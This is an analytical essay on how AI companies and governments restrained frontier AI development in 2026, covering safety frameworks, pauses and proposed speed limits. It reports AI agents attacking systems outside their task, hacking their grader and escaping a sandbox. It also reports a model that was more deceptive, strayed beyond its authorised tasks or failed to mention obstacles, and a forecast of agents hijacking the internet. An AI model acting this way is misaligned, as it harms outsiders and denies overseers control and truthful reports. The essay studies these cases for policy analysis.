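In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, for use in securing their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

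Anthropic had built the model and released it to a few customers, declining only to release it widely. Two months later it moved to the second kind of restraint, a version it could confine. Its stated fear was that people would use the model to attack other people's computers. Some of that harm could have come back to Anthropic, which depends on the same software as everyone else, but most of it would have spilled over onto others.

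The company could also expect lawsuits and an angry government if criminals used its product in a large attack. Those risks and concern for the victims would have been reason enough to wait, and the delay gave defenders time to repair their systems. The Mythos decision is therefore good evidence that an AI company will give up sales to reduce a danger, but we can learn little from it about fear of losing control.

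In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry behind that decision misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to release its models in steps so that society can adjust to each one. False alarms like this can make a developer take the next warning less seriously, but they are poor evidence about a model with abilities that GPT-2 lacked.

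### OpenAI pauses training after an escape

OpenAI faced a danger closer to loss of control in the summer of 2026. Amodei describes how a large group of the company's AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. This became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, partly after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

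On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a forthcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that had underscored the growing risks.

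Of all the company decisions of 2026, OpenAI's comes closest to supporting the claim that fear of blowback restrains developers. OpenAI's fear was on record, and the company had just seen a small example of what it feared. It then stopped some development, rather than just delaying a product, without waiting for its main rival to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its own safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

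However, the pause was temporary, and OpenAI used it to make the work safer before resuming it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the company's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing. By the autumn, customers were using GPT-6 Astra. In its November post, OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". This may have been a second pause or a continuation of the first. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost.

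OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked outsiders, which exposed it to legal claims. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes a wave of similar disclosures, including one from Meta, and increasing efforts by lawmakers to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second escape could have frightened investors. Any company in that position might have paused, even if its managers saw no danger to humanity.

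### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The release had been due in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

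This was restraint of the third kind, since OpenAI had built the model and chose not to sell it. The model's faults were early, mild forms of the behaviour that could lead to loss of control, but customers would also notice them. A company that uses an AI agent to update its accounts does not want one that hides its mistakes or opens unrelated files. Joseph Carlsmith made a similar point when he remarked that nobody would buy a household robot that killed cats. OpenAI could therefore have withheld the model for ordinary commercial reasons.

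The decision caused only a short delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the planned date for GPT-6.1. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles it had met. In practice, OpenAI's standard may have been that a new model should behave at least about as well as the one already on sale. That standard would keep a company's models from getting worse, but a company whose existing model was already too dangerous could still release another like it.

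OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which appeared on the day the company confirmed the decision, proposes a stricter standard. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. This would move the check from release to training, where the Hugging Face incident suggests it is needed. OpenAI calls the full version an aspiration and was still working out the rules.

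### What happens to a company's promises if a rival goes ahead

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangers require which safeguards before it trains or releases a model. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In its first version, Anthropic promised to pause development if a model was about to reach a dangerous level before the matching safeguards were ready. If companies keep such promises only while their rivals do the same, the frameworks offer little protection in a race.

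Anthropic has widened its exceptions over time. The 2023 version allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic could weaken its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that Anthropic's share of the added risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

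Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced the company's promise to pause dangerous AI development. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

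In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee plays down the change, noting that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might if others did not keep similar commitments. The earlier exceptions did allow for this, but a company that used them had to show that a rival had actually created a serious risk. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it now fears, a careful developer pausing while reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It changed its promise before any rival had forced it to, because it expected rivals to go ahead.

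One threshold in the policy covers AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, or that plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's own plan at that point includes ambitious security projects, complete records of its development work, tests of its models' behaviour and reports for outside reviewers. The policy also recommends that the industry make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, but Anthropic does not promise unconditionally to hold back until it can make that argument.

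Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. It says it will follow the recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. TIME reported in February 2026 that the new policy also promises a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company in the lead has the least to lose by waiting, so this promise is easier to keep. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions apply.

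OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 instead allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. Altman's principles of April 2026 retain little of the charter's promise beyond an expectation that OpenAI will at times have to work with other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

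The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework makes the broadest reservation. It states that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone adopts them, so the company's own adoption may depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, sets out steps the company must follow before it relaxes any safeguards.

All three companies thus treat a rival's conduct as a reason to reconsider their own safeguards. Such conditional promises make mutual restraint possible in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, but they depend on the least careful developer. If one company drops a safeguard, the other two could have grounds to do the same, and a company outside the arrangement could also set off this sequence.

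### The call for a joint slowdown

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, about a month after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down. He gave two reasons for wanting slower progress. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

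An outbreak on that scale would be blowback for any AI company, because its business depends on the same internet. Amodei urged every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, and admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. His essay is a rare case of a developer describing a specific way its own kind of product could escape control and asking for limits before that happens.

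He proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

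The first step requires a company to give up some secrecy but does not by itself slow development. The second would, and Amodei made it depend on other companies and on government support. That is consistent with the race calculation, in which a developer that would not stop alone can gain by stopping if its rivals do too. Amodei proposed making sure companies take enough time over safety, not halting training.

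Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call for an AI slowdown, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Constantin notes earlier calls, including one in July from 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) notes that Amodei's essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee had quit over safety. Companies that compete fiercely for researchers have reason to listen to them, so the executives may have been responding to pressure from staff as well as to fear of the technology.

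Karpf is also suspicious because Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A limit on everyone's speed would tend to preserve the leader's position, and Karpf does not think the industry should police itself. The point about motive is fair, but it does not apply to Altman, whose company Karpf describes as losing to Anthropic. A selfish motive also does not make the proposal wrong. If fear of blowback does restrain developers, we would expect self-interest and safety to favor the same choice.

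AI company leaders' public support for slowing down quickly drew a lawsuit. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back production or improvements, because customers then pay more for less. A pact to delay better AI models looks similar, even if its purpose is safety.

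Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce later asked antitrust experts about an exemption for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. At Asilomar in 1975, lawyers' warnings about liability pushed biologists towards caution. But for AI companies, the threat of liability discourages the kind of restraint they say they want, because each can slow down alone without antitrust risk but could be sued if it arranges for the others to do the same.

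On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had, on its own, paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause came three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, so the company had little to lose at first. It stands to lose more the longer the pause lasts and the more its rivals release.

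Pausing releases also does little to reduce the danger Amodei emphasises, recursive self-improvement, because an AI company can use an unreleased model to design the next one. In the same essay, Amodei asked for a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Those limits would apply to work inside the company. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

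### What would a speed limit measure?

Any joint limit needs a quantity that each company can measure and others can check. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of its training. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. Altman and Brockman backed a version of the idea on 30 November, using perplexity, which expresses the same measure differently. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

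Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, information that AI companies rarely share. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in this one. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the abilities a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined scale of ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also cheat at almost no cost by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes the same objection with the example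 of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

Kaplan's third objection is the most serious because it suggests the limit could increase the danger. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

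Larsen and colleagues still consider a limit on perplexity better than no limit, but worse than other ways of slowing down. Pachocki had conceded several weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress made outside pretraining. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki expects that better training methods could bring another burst of progress as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

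Kaplan also says that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, have driven most of the recent growth in AI's abilities, although he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This matters for enforcement because Katzke and Futerman had hoped that satellites could verify an agreement by watching for enormous data centres, and satellites cannot detect better algorithms. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how each company divides its computing power. Inspectors would have to be inside a company to confirm any of these figures, so Amodei's embedded evaluators could help.

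By early December, the two companies had disclosed data that rivals normally keep secret and were arguing in public about how to limit themselves. That is more than the formal race models would predict for close competitors. But neither company had accepted a joint limit or committed to one that applied regardless of what the other did.

### What governments have done

The United States government used its power over AI companies most forcefully in June 2026. An executive order that month set up a voluntary framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Then, on 12 June, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many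 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the country has a licensing system in practice, though the order disclaims one.

The Commerce Department took a leading Anthropic product off the market for 19 days, the step that a company afraid of its rivals finds hardest to take. But the order affected access to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from developing new ones. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, so their use suggests that officials worried about adversaries using the models, but not that they expected Anthropic to lose control of them. The administration has refused to release information about the testing framework, so its reasoning is hard to check.

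President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Its commitments are voluntary, and Amodei says they include steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for them, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

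These measures subject the companies to more scrutiny than a test before release does, and an auditor might notice a dangerous training run while someone could still stop it. Whether that slows development depends on what happens after an auditor objects. Under a voluntary accord, the company decides how to respond, and the frameworks described above allow it to consider what its rivals are doing.

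State laws have a similar limit. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. GovAI traces both laws back to the companies' own frameworks. The laws make it harder for a company to hide or ignore its rules, but the company can still rewrite them, as Anthropic did less than two months after California's law took effect. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI regulation. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability is enough, and the earlier calculation supports his doubt. A court can make a company pay for spillover, which raises L, but only up to what the company owns, and no court could collect after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

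Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has described the fear more directly than most heads of government. On 30 November he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of it. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so for now his call restricts neither development nor release. That order matters because the period covered by Amodei's forecast of agents able to take over the internet ends in September 2027.

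China's leaders, like the American companies, say they fear losing control of AI but are pushing for its rapid adoption. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for early warning and emergency response systems to keep it safe and controllable. That September an official Chinese safety framework listed loss of control among the dangers. Weeks earlier, the government had set a target for AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027.

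The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would restrict 23 AI technologies, including the deployment of some models abroad. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) lists preventing misuse among the commerce ministry's aims, but Chinese developers could still build the same models at home. China and the United States are also setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds. The hotline could help one country respond after the other lost control of a system, and it might make each a little more willing to believe the other's warnings, but it does not require either country to stop building.
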